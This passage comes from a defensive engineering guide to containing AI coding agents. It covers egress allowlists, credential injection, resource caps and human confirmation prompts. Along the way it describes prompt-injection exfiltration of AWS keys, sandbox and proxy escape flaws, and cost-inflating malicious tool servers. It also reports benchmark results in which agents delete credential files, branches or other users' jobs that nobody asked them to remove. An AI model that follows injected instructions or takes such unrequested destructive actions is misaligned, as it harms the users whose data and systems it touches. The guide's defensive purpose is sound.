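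Egress restriction does less against host compromise, because code can attack the kernel or the sandbox's engine without using the network. It hinders attacks that must download another program or wait for instructions. In April 2026, attackers tampered with editor extensions for the security scanner KICS, according to a BleepingComputer report relayed by Random Chaos. The extensions fetched a hidden component from GitHub, so a filter that didn't allow GitHub would have stopped the download. But a coding agent can do some of an outside operator's work itself. The harness returns error messages to the model, so a model following injected instructions can revise a failed attack without the sandbox connecting to the attacker.

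Egress restriction doesn't prevent resource exhaustion, because an endless loop needs no network. A list of allowed host names doesn't prevent damage to a service on the list. Rules about paths and methods can prevent some of this damage. Tuttle gives the example of code that may submit results to one address of a service but may not read the service's other resources.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

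An egress filter doesn't stop a password from appearing in the reply to a hostile customer, so the team should keep the password out of the sandbox. They can do this with credential injection, in which the proxy holds the real credential and adds it to approved requests after they leave the sandbox.

In Ghosh's version, the code has only a placeholder, a random string that looks like a key. When the code sends a request to the key's service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one agreed part of the request. The proxy blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read. It also removes the real key from the service's responses, in case the service repeats it. A customer who prints the environment variables gets only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else.

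The proxy usually has to decrypt the requests it changes, which requires managing certificates. Anthropic suggests using a custom tool instead. For example, the code sends a request to a program outside the sandbox, which logs in to a code repository and fetches from it. This avoids decryption, but the team has to provide a tool for each service.

Injection prevents code from copying a key, but the code can still use it while the sandbox runs. According to @IT, Docker notes that an SSH key file stays on the developer's machine, but code in the sandbox can still request a login with it. Credentials therefore need narrow permissions too, because a token that can delete repositories is dangerous even if nobody can steal it. Narrow permissions also help if a key leaks. In the Stony Brook experiment, scanners emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys but spent nothing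 through the restricted ones.

Credential injection failed in Docker Sandboxes because of a flaw that Docker patched on 30 November 2026 (CVE-2026-136998). The attack relied on an agent kit, a third-party add-on that can specify where the proxy should send a credential. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains how it worked. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the key. On later runs, Docker checked that the developer had approved the AI service, but not that the destination was one of the recorded domains. If an update to the kit changed the destination to an attacker's server, the proxy sent the real key there without asking again. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection and did not record that the proxy had added a key.

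The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. PCQuest gives the affected versions as 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. An attacker first had to control an update to a kit that the developer already trusted, which is harder than planting text in a web page. Even so, when one proxy holds every real key, a single missing check can expose them all. PCQuest advises developers to upgrade, review their kits' permissions and replace any keys that may have leaked.

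### Where allowlists fail

An allowed service can be taken over. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, the models had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service became their main route to the internet. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, and enforces this with two independent layers of network controls.

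The software company GitLab concludes in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) that allowing code to connect to a service also gives an attacker who takes over that service access to everything it can reach. GitLab advises limiting the package service's own connections to the registries it needs, blocking functions not needed for downloading packages, and securing the service as if it faced the public internet. Few small teams run models as capable as the ones in that incident with safeguards switched off, but the first two measures are still worth taking because they are mostly changes to settings.

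The filter can also have bugs. In October 2026, Smalley reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found a way for data to leave Vercel Sandbox through an approved server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so its records looked normal. AIR said that Vercel needed time to fix the flaw, and that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting it. Vercel had taken the sandbox's firewall seriously enough to offer $1 million in a challenge that included defeating it, as ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes. A small team that builds its own filter should expect to miss flaws too.

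Even a filter that works perfectly lets data reach every destination on the allowlist. In the KICS case, the attackers sent the stolen credentials to a lookalike web domain, which an allowlist would have blocked, and to public GitHub repositories that the attack created automatically. Many developers' allowlists include GitHub, so the second copy could have left through an approved connection. Ghosh says his system does not judge the data sent to allowed hosts. He also warns that some package services, such as the one for Go, fetch material on the caller's behalf and can pass data on. The later comparison of infrastructure controls and code checks covers experiments from November 2026 on approved destinations.

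Rules about methods and paths narrow this gap but don't close it. Allowing only requests that fetch something would stop code from creating a GitHub repository through the website's usual interface. But the npm package described earlier sent its stolen data in that kind of request, which is possible because a web address can contain data. Little research addresses the problem, and Rashidi's survey places only one paper under network egress control. That paper's design reduces outgoing information to the level of detail the task requires, and it substantially lowered the success of simulated attacks on agents that exchange messages. This approach suits structured messages better than arbitrary code, which can disguise data in many ways.

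### What it costs

The filter itself can take little money or effort to set up. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the process sandbox from the previous section, includes a proxy. The developer only has to list the allowed domains. Tuttle says every Vercel Sandbox includes the firewall, even for users without a payment method. Building the same protection by hand takes more work. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes one set-up on a developer's laptop, with a proxy, a file of permitted sites, and three sets of firewall rules to keep the agent's traffic on the intended route.

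The larger cost comes from builds and scripts that need packages. The hosted feature can often avoid this cost by running code without network access, in an image that already has the needed packages installed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that sandboxes for running code typically have no outside access.

A coding agent on a laptop needs to reach more destinations, which may include a code host, several package registries and the documentation for whatever the developer is using. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, uses an allowlist of 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code's web version. Someone has to keep such a list current, and each entry is another place data can go. Docker warns, in advice summarised by @IT, that default-deny with a long allowlist is closer to default-allow than it looks. A team should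 start with the few services its own projects use and add others when a build fails without them.

Two features in *Avalon-M1* make egress restriction easier. In audit mode, the proxy logs the connections it would refuse without blocking them, so the team can see which connections a normal week of work needs before enforcing the allowlist. Once the allowlist is enforced, the proxy returns an error with a reason, so a program stops immediately instead of hanging.

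The team can also give the sandbox different rules at different times. Vercel suggests allowing full internet access while the sandbox installs its packages, then switching to a strict policy before the untrusted code runs. The switch has to end existing connections as well as prevent new ones, and *Avalon-M1* closes every connection from the old policy before the agent's first command. The weakness of this approach, as the npm example shows, is that installation scripts run while the network is open, so the sandbox should not contain private data or real keys at that stage.

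A mirror, the company's own copy of the packages it uses, is a compromise between an open registry and no packages at all. A separate job, outside the sandbox's network, downloads new versions and copies them to the mirror. The sandbox can read from the mirror but can't write to it. The mirror has no onward connection, so an attacker who takes it over still has no route out through it. A malicious package could still arrive in the copy, but its script would have nowhere to send a stolen key.

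A full mirror takes up disk space, adds a server to patch, and makes people wait when they need a package it doesn't have. GitLab's looser option, a package service that can contact only the registries it serves, avoids most of the wait but leaves a path to the outside. For a small team, a full mirror makes most sense when the hosted feature handles sensitive data and its packages change often. If the packages rarely change, a prepared image with no network gives similar protection with less work.

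| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress restriction | Reduces: hampers attacks that need a download or an outside operator | Removes for unlisted destinations, including remote control, while the filter holds and covers name lookups; listed destinations and the program's own output stay open | Unchanged | Unchanged by a list of host names; reduces if rules also limit paths and methods |

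## Resource limits: capping time, memory, disk and spending

Generated code can run an endless loop even in a sandbox with no network access. Resource limits stop or slow such a program once it has used a set amount of time, memory, disk space or money.

On Linux, most of these limits come from control groups. A control group is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and caps. Any process the generated code starts joins the same group, so the code can't avoid a limit by splitting its work among many processes. Docker creates a control group for each container, and the team sets the limits when it starts the container. Macs don't have control groups, so a developer using one has to run the agent in a Linux container or virtual machine to get these limits.

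### The seven caps

| Cap | What enforces it | What happens at the limit | Runaway program it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock timeout | The harness | The harness kills the program | An endless loop, or a wait for a reply that never comes |
| Processor share | Control group (`cpu.max`) | The kernel slows the program down | A calculation that takes over every processor |
| Memory | Control group (`memory.max`) | The kernel kills a process in the group | A list that keeps growing |
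| Number of processes | Control group (`pids.max`) | The kernel refuses to start another process | A fork bomb, which keeps starting copies of itself |
| Disk quota | The file system, or a workspace of fixed size | Further writes fail | A log file that keeps growing |
| Output size | The harness | The harness cuts the output short | A loop that prints on every pass |
| Spending cap | A gateway between the agent and the paid services | The gateway refuses further calls | An agent that keeps retrying a failed task |

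A wall-clock timeout limits elapsed time, but some products limit only the time a program spends computing. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small models, allows 30 to 60 seconds of processor time. A program waiting for a reply uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory, so a wall-clock timeout is needed as well.

The processor cap limits how much processor time a program can use but doesn't end the program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, `cpu.max` takes two numbers, the processor time a group may use in each period and the length of that period. Setting both to 100,000 microseconds gives the group the equivalent of one full processor. An endless loop would still run forever, but it would take up only one processor's worth of time and leave the rest free.

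When a group reaches its memory cap and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process inside the group and leaves the rest of the machine alone. One optional setting makes the kernel kill every process in the group, so that no half-working program remains. Another caps swap, the disk space the kernel uses when memory runs short. Without a swap cap, a program can reach its memory limit and keep growing onto the disk.

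Disk space is easy to overlook because the control group's disk setting, `io.max`, limits read and write speed but not the amount stored. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models as agents that tried to trigger known software flaws. In a preliminary run, the smallest model got into a loop and filled the writable disk. The researchers then made the system files read-only and gave two temporary folders fixed sizes of 8 GB and 2 GB. They kept these folders in memory, and the kernel counts the files in them towards the group's memory use, so a team copying this approach has to leave room for them under the memory cap.

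Output needs a size cap because the harness adds it to the prompt and resends it to the model with every later call. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated tasks such as airline and telecom customer service, with repetitive text planted in one tool response per task. As the planted text grew from 64 to 512 KiB, an undefended agent's token use rose from 285,500 to 912,800, while an agent with the paper's defence used between 201,400 and 219,300. The defence combines size limits with token budgets and other measures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the size limits achieve alone.

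In the same study, the gateway enforces the spending cap by reserving the most that each model call could cost before the call runs. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use. If the remaining budget can't cover the next call's maximum cost, the gateway refuses the call, so the last call can't overshoot the cap.

A spending cap should cover the whole run as well as each call. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that makes an agent call the same tool repeatedly and write long outputs. The user still gets the right answer, so they have no reason to complain until the bill arrives. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses the term "economic denial of service" for attacks that deliberately run up a victim's cloud costs.

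Spending caps stop an attacker from running up an unlimited bill, but the attacker can still make the customer's task fail, and a cap can make that more likely. Chen and colleagues found that without an attack, the defended and undefended agents both completed 76% of tasks with one model, and the defended agent did slightly better with another. Under the heaviest version of an attack that planted large blocks of text in several tool responses, the defended agent completed 43% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 57%.

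### How many runs fit on one server

Suppose the hosted data-analysis feature runs on a server with 64 GB of memory. The company reserves 8 GB for the operating system and the harness, and caps each run at 2 GB. The server can then hold (64 − 8) / 2 = 28 runs at once, and further requests wait in a queue.

The Linux kernel allows the memory limits of several groups to add up to more than the machine has, according to its documentation. The company could allow 40 runs, assuming most need much less than 2 GB, but the server could run out of memory if enough of them grew at once. A small team that can't watch its servers closely is safer with 28.

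Suppose a bug in the prompt makes the model write an endless loop for 100 requests. Each loop uses one processor until a timeout stops it after 10 minutes, so together they use 1,000 processor-minutes, or about 16.7 processor-hours. If all 100 requests arrive together, they run in four batches and keep the server full for most of 40 minutes. That delay probably costs the company more than the electricity or the cloud bill.

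### Choosing the timeout

A shorter timeout wastes less money on runaway programs but stops more slow, legitimate jobs. The table below compares three timeouts for a month with 100 endless loops. The other figures are invented for illustration: each lost job costs the company $1, an ordinary processor costs $0.05 an hour, and a machine with a graphics processor costs $5 an hour.

| Timeout | Honest jobs lost | Hours used by the 100 loops | Total cost, ordinary processor | Total cost, graphics processor |
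|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 1.7 | $300.08 | $308.33 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 16.7 | $20.83 | $103.33 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 100 | $10.00 | $505.00 |

The longest timeout costs least on ordinary processors, because computing on them is so cheap, while 10 minutes is best on graphics processors. The table doesn't include the time other customers spend waiting. For a busy hosted feature, this waiting favours a shorter limit even on ordinary processors, perhaps with a separate queue for customers who know their job is long.

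Agents on difficult tasks face the same trade-off over a longer period. García-Carrasco and colleagues stopped each run after two hours, twice the benchmark harness's own limit. One model still hit the limit in 7 of its 12 runs on the four hardest tasks, and succeeded in 4. A compressed version of the same model, which produced text nearly twice as fast, succeeded in 8. In two of those 8 runs, it produced more text than the slower version could have produced within the limit. The slower version would therefore probably have succeeded more often with more time.

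But most long runs were wasted. Across all the models, failed runs used 94% of the tokens spent on the hardest tasks. One agent submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte, until the timeout ended the run. A limit on the number of attempts would have stopped it sooner. From the third attempt onward, each try had about a 3% chance of success. Even so, another agent made the same mistake 27 times, noticed it and solved the task on its 28th try. A team has to decide how much to spend on the chance of a late recovery.

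The study also supports a separate timeout for each command. Of the 17 runs that the harness terminated, 11 were stuck in a single test program. On that task, one model set time limits on many of its commands, so it could carry on after one hung. That model's compressed version didn't, and in two of its three runs a hung command blocked the agent until the harness ended the run. A harness shouldn't rely on the model to set these limits. It can stop any command after a few minutes and return an error, with a longer timeout for the whole run.

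### Why refusals are no substitute

A model could in principle decline to write code that wastes resources. *Running in CIRCLE?*, published in July 2025 by Gabriel Chua of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested how often models do. The benchmark has 1,260 prompts that ask a hosted code interpreter to use up processor time, memory or disk. Sixty make the request openly, for example by asking it to encode and decode random data for at least 90 seconds. The other 1,200 combine each of 60 further requests with 20 cover stories, such as a claim that the load will help tune an automatic scaling system.

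Chua gave the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google, ran the code they wrote, and used GPT-4.1 to classify the results. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often (7.1%) and GPT-4.1 least often (0.5%), but o4-mini also carried out the largest share of requests in full (70.2%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview timed out most often (65.1%). Chua attributes many of the Gemini timeouts to Google's 30-second limit on code execution, which in those cases stopped requests that the model had not refused.

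These scores are out of date, since all seven models are well behind current ones and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. They also overstate the danger somewhat, because Chua kept the requests within the usual memory limits of hosted interpreters, so many were harmless to run and refusing them would have been overcautious. Comparisons with other refusal tests are unreliable. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 sets of test prompts, including CIRCLE, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets measure different things. They also found that none of the sets reported a standard measure of agreement between the judges who labelled the refusals.

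The caps would still be necessary if a newer model scored better, because a model can write an endless loop by mistake even when there is no harmful request to refuse. Checking the code before running it helps only with obvious cases, and Shinde and colleagues relied on an overall timeout for deadlocks and some loops.

### Cost and coverage

Resource limits cost little to add because the kernel already provides most of them. The team mainly has to find out what ordinary jobs need. The kernel records each control group's peak memory and process count, so a week of normal use gives a reasonable starting point for the limits. A hosted service such as Anthropic's sets the machine limits, and its customers only have to add a timeout and a spending cap.

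The caps cover nearly all resource overuse because generated code, whatever its purpose, can't use the processor, memory or disk without going through the kernel. The caps don't prevent waste below the limit. The Linux kernel documentation describes memory accounting as "not completely water-tight", and a group of processes can briefly exceed its limit.

Resource limits do almost nothing about the other three classes of harm, which need few resources. A stolen password is a few dozen bytes, and code can send it in a fraction of a second and add a line to a shell start-up file even faster. In the earlier file-deletion case, the agent removed about 470 files a second, so even a five-second timeout would have let it delete more than 2,000.

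### How the limits fail

The most common gap is probably a cap that nobody set. Control groups place no limit on processor time, memory or processes by default. A team that sets only a timeout and a memory cap is still exposed to fork bombs, which can use up the host's process IDs before they reach the memory cap. *EffGen* covers this by limiting its Docker sandbox to 100 processes. The caps are easy to test on a spare machine with one small program for each resource that tries to exceed its cap. Each program should fail without disturbing anything else.

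Limits on each run don't stop a user from starting many runs. In the sizing example, one customer with 28 browser tabs could fill the server without exceeding any of those limits. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends tracking a rolling budget for each user or key, and delaying or separating that user's jobs when the budget runs out. The company could also limit each customer to two runs at a time, so that it would take 14 customers to fill the server. It still needs a spending cap for the whole service, because an attacker can open more accounts.

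Finally, a process can keep running after its run should have ended. When a timeout expires, a simple harness kills only the program it started. Any background processes which that program launched can keep using memory and processor time after the harness reports the run as finished. On a laptop, this might be a test server that the coding agent started and never stopped. Linux has a setting, `cgroup.kill`, that ends every process in a group, including any that start while the kernel is killing the others. Removing the container after each run has the same effect and also clears its temporary files.

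| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removes beyond the caps, if they cover every resource, each user and the whole service; waste below the caps remains | Unchanged, apart from cutting short a long-running action |

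## Human confirmation: asking a person before the code acts

An agent can delete the wrong table from a database without leaving its sandbox, contacting an unapproved address or using much memory. The deletion is harmful only because the developer didn't want it, which neither the kernel nor a proxy can detect. Human confirmation leaves the decision to a person who knows what they intended.

### From request to answer

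The harness asks the question, because every action the model requests passes through it. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a project's history) from the team's shared repository:

1. The model requests the command.
2. The harness compares the command with its rules, which allow some actions, forbid others and require an answer for the rest.
3. The harness pauses and shows the developer the command.
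4. The developer allows it once, allows it from now on, or refuses.
5. The harness either runs the command or returns the refusal to the model.

The rules in step 2 can be very strict. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default at the time required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for safe commands such as `echo`, which only prints text.

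The choice in step 4 matters because a lasting approval can cover more than the person intended. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. A user chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the user's name. OpenClaw recorded the approval for the shell that ran `whoami`, and that shell can run any command. NVIDIA considers a single approval for many runs inadequate and recommends a fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules.

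After a refusal, the model may look for another way to do the same thing. Claude Code can use software to approve actions in the user's place (see the next section), but its way of handling refusals would also suit a human approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness tells the model to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the process because nobody can answer.

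On the laptop, the developer answers the questions and can usually read a shell command. In the hosted data-analysis feature, only the customer is present, and they may not know any Python. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and its *How we contain Claude across products* argues that a non-technical user shouldn't have to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp`. A customer could still answer a plain question such as "Delete 312 of your 5,000 rows?" That protects honest customers from the model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the company from a hostile customer, who will approve their own attack.

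### Actions that nobody requested

Confirmation is the only one of the four main controls that can stop an action because it is unwanted, even though the code has permission to take it.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete every branch in the shared repository that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. The log also includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database. A person who saw the exact target before the command ran could have stopped any of these actions.

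*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures Rashidi cites, measured how often agents take actions that nobody requested. Each of its 500 scenarios combines a harmless request with something the agent should leave alone. In the main example, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the credentials for a production system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

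The researchers tested the four products with six models in about 7,500 runs. Automatic rules compared the files before and after each run and searched the logs for forbidden actions. The table shows the share of runs with at least one forbidden action, for the three models tested in every product. The last column shows how often each product completed its task.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
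|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as a harness that asks before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model and completed slightly more tasks than the others. This result suggests that a harness can be more cautious without completing fewer tasks. It doesn't show how many bad actions people would catch, because the researchers switched off the approval step and nobody answered any questions. The products also differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap.

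The absolute rates are probably a little high. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, and of the 25 that the rules had flagged, they judged 6 acceptable. The models are also no longer current, so the comparison between products is more useful than any single percentage.

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios, which the researchers ran with the GLM-4.6 model. Each scenario had two versions, one with a block of text stating what the user had authorised and one without it. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. Qu and colleagues chose these scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper limit. In the 500 scenarios, where other details varied as well, stating the limits explicitly lowered the rate for GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It costs nothing to write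 "only delete files in the temp folder" in a request, but a team shouldn't rely on it in place of a control.

### Choosing when to ask

A developer who answers 60 questions a day at 20 seconds each spends 20 minutes a day on them, or about 73 hours over 220 working days. The 20-minute estimate is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw operator who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then turned the setting down. The agent also sits idle whenever the developer is away from the screen.

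A team can spend less time on confirmations by letting code run freely inside the sandbox and having the harness ask a person only when a command tries to write outside the workspace or contact a new address. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The same cut would reduce 60 questions a day to about 10, which would take just over three minutes to answer. However, Anthropic makes Claude Code, and a team whose sandbox blocks actions it often needs would see a smaller drop.

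Another option is to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a cloud database or publishing a release. The table uses an assumed rate of three such actions a day.

| The harness asks about | Questions a day | Time at 20 seconds each | What runs without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 60 | 20 minutes | Only a short list of safe commands |
| Departures from the sandbox rules | About 10 | About 3 minutes | Everything the sandbox permits, including damage to data the code may change |
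| Irreversible actions | 3 | 1 minute | Everything else, including any irreversible action the harness doesn't recognise |

Asking a person only about departures from the sandbox rules leaves a serious gap, because harmful authorised actions never trigger a question. If the agent has a password for the production database and the database's address is on the allowlist, it can delete a table without asking anyone. Questions about departures from the rules help with host compromise and exfiltration. To address harmful authorised actions too, the team has to add questions about irreversible actions. The two sets come to about 13 questions a day and take a little over four minutes.

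The harness then needs a way to recognise irreversible actions. Searching commands for words like "delete" has the same weakness as the denylists described earlier. Moving the dangerous permission out of the sandbox is more reliable. For example, the hosted feature can give generated code a read-only database account and provide a separate tool for deletions. The tool holds the write password and prompts the customer to confirm each use, so the code can't delete anything without triggering the prompt, however the code is written.

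Anthropic's default rules for its automated approver are a useful starting point for deciding which actions need approval. They cover overwriting a repository's history, deleting cloud storage in bulk, releasing software to production, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. A small team can probably list its own equivalents in an afternoon, because few of its systems hold data it couldn't restore.

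### Approving out of habit

Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share had risen to 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe and deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

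Developers working on their own projects may do better than this, because the testers used an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with software, so it had a reason to stress how badly people perform. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve", a risk NVIDIA also warns about. Approval stopped the most attacks in an experiment covered in a later section, so the result may depend a good deal on the people and the questions they are asked.

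If the 13.6% figure applied to the developer with 60 questions a day, spending 20 minutes a day answering them would catch about one dangerous command in seven, which is poor value for most teams.

Many people avoid confirmation prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command, and many others allow any Python or Node.js program, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

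Zhang and colleagues looked for similar habits among OpenClaw users. In April 2026, they collected 104 configuration files published on GitHub, 82 of which were usable after they removed duplicates and unreadable files. The collection included 36 backups of users' own settings and 14 active deployments. None of these 50 files restricted which commands the agent could run or turned on the sandbox. Yet 29 of the 36 backups required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent, so these users had thought about security.

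The sample is small, and people who publish their configuration files may be less careful than others. But users also had reasons to give up on approvals. The researchers found 14 GitHub reports of failures in OpenClaw's approval system, including one that a security setting had no effect in a particular version. A team that adds confirmation should check every few months whether people have turned it off.

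### When the approval doesn't match what runs

Even if a person reads the code carefully, it can change after they approve it and before the machine runs it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Suppose a developer reads `analysis.py`, finds it harmless and allows `python analysis.py` from now on. The agent can later rewrite the file, and the harness will run the new version without asking, because the command is the same. To prevent this, the harness can record a fingerprint of the file when the developer approves it and ask again if the fingerprint has changed. The fingerprint doesn't cover other files the script loads or anything it downloads, so those need the sandbox and the egress filter.

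Anthropic points out that a developer can read a locally installed tool and lock its version, but a tool on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after the developer approves it. Similarly, the Docker flaw described earlier meant that an approved add-on could later send a key to a different destination.

Code can also run before the person has answered. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project's folder the first time they open it. According to *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 1.0.111 could execute code from the project before the developer accepted. The attack worked only if the developer started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is ordinary when reviewing a stranger's contribution.

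According to Anthropic, an attacker could exploit this kind of flaw by including a settings file in a repository that defined a hook, one of the automatic commands described in the section on sandboxing. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before it displayed the question, so the hook ran regardless of the developer's answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before consent. It fixed each problem by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before reading the project's settings. Rashidi describes a related flaw, patched in version 2.0.65, that let a malicious repository steal data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust.

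Both flaws have patches, so keeping the harness up to date deals with them. A team building its own harness can test for the same mistake using a sample project that contains a hook to create an empty file. The team opens the project and refuses to trust it. If the file exists afterwards, the harness ran the hook without permission.

### Fewer and better questions

The figures on habit are a better argument against asking about every command than for dropping confirmation altogether. In Anthropic's study, people caught over three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. A developer who answers 13 questions a day never reaches that point. But even early in a session, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so the questions also have to be easier to judge.

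People do reject proposals when they understand what they are deciding. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about the design of the work rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

People can answer a confirmation question more easily when it describes the effects of a command instead of the command itself. In the earlier case of the 48,218 deleted files, a developer deciding whether to approve the agent's cleanup script would have had to notice the gap in its safeguard. Almost anyone would have refused if the harness had first worked out what the script would do and then asked, "Delete 48,218 files, including files outside the test copy?"

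The harness can work out the script's effects by running it on a separate layer, as described in the section on sandboxing, and counting the changes. Those changes are easy to discard, so the harness may not need to interrupt the developer.

### Undo instead of approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) builds on this idea. Rashidi reports that its authors reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users typically had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and approving its actions constantly. Their alternative is a file system called YoloFS, which works as follows:

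1. The agent runs a command without asking.
2. YoloFS keeps every change in a separate staging area, so the real files stay as they were.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what it changed and which files it couldn't access. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it has made a mistake.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them.

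Having the user review the result once, before it becomes permanent, replaces dozens of questions and also helps with mistakes that nobody would have noticed in advance. The delay can be small. Rashidi cites a system called DeltaBox that saves and restores an agent's state in under 10 milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

Most small teams already use version control, which can provide part of this benefit. Anthropic's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, partly because the developer can review those edits later. Version control only protects committed versions of the files it tracks. It wouldn't have recovered the `.env.old` file in the benchmark if the project excluded credentials from its history, as projects normally should.

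Undoing changes to a file system can't recall an email, take back a stolen password or reverse a payment. A database on another server needs its own backups that the agent can't delete. Qu and colleagues note that in the PocketOS case, the backup was on the same storage volume as the production database and was lost with it. Developers can also start approving the final review out of habit. Someone who faces 400 changed files at the end of the day may apply them all without looking, so the review should list deletions and changes to sensitive files first.

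It makes sense for a small team to make file changes reversible and ask a person only before actions outside the machine that nobody can undo. This takes some work to set up, but it cuts the time spent on confirmations to a few minutes a day.

### The other vulnerability classes

Asking a person before the code writes outside the workspace reduces host compromise, but only if the person recognises a dangerous file. For the most sensitive files, the outright block described in the section on sandboxing is safer.

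Human confirmation reduces exfiltration by asking a person before the code contacts a new address. This fails if someone has already deceived the person being asked. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An employee who believes the task is genuine will probably approve its steps too, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation.

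Confirmation offers little protection against resource exhaustion, because a person can rarely tell from a command that it will run forever. A developer who is watching can interrupt a runaway program, but a timeout does that without anyone present.

| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | Reduces: a person can refuse writes outside the workspace | Reduces: a person can refuse new destinations, unless someone has deceived them | Mostly unchanged | Reduces: stops unwanted actions if the harness asks about them, the person reads the question, and the approved action is the one that runs |

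## Checking the code before it runs

People who have too many commands to read tend to approve dangerous ones, which is why many products instead use software to check the code before each run. The simplest checks search for forbidden words. The strictest accept only programs built from a short list of permitted operations.

| Check | What it examines | What decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
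| Command denylist | The text of the command | A match with a forbidden pattern | Other commands with the same effect |
| Syntax-tree inspection | The parsed program | Forbidden imports, calls or structures | What libraries do internally, and values that exist only while the program runs |
| Security scanner | The source code, sometimes including the path data takes through it | Rules that describe known weaknesses | Weaknesses without a rule, and ordinary operations on the wrong target |
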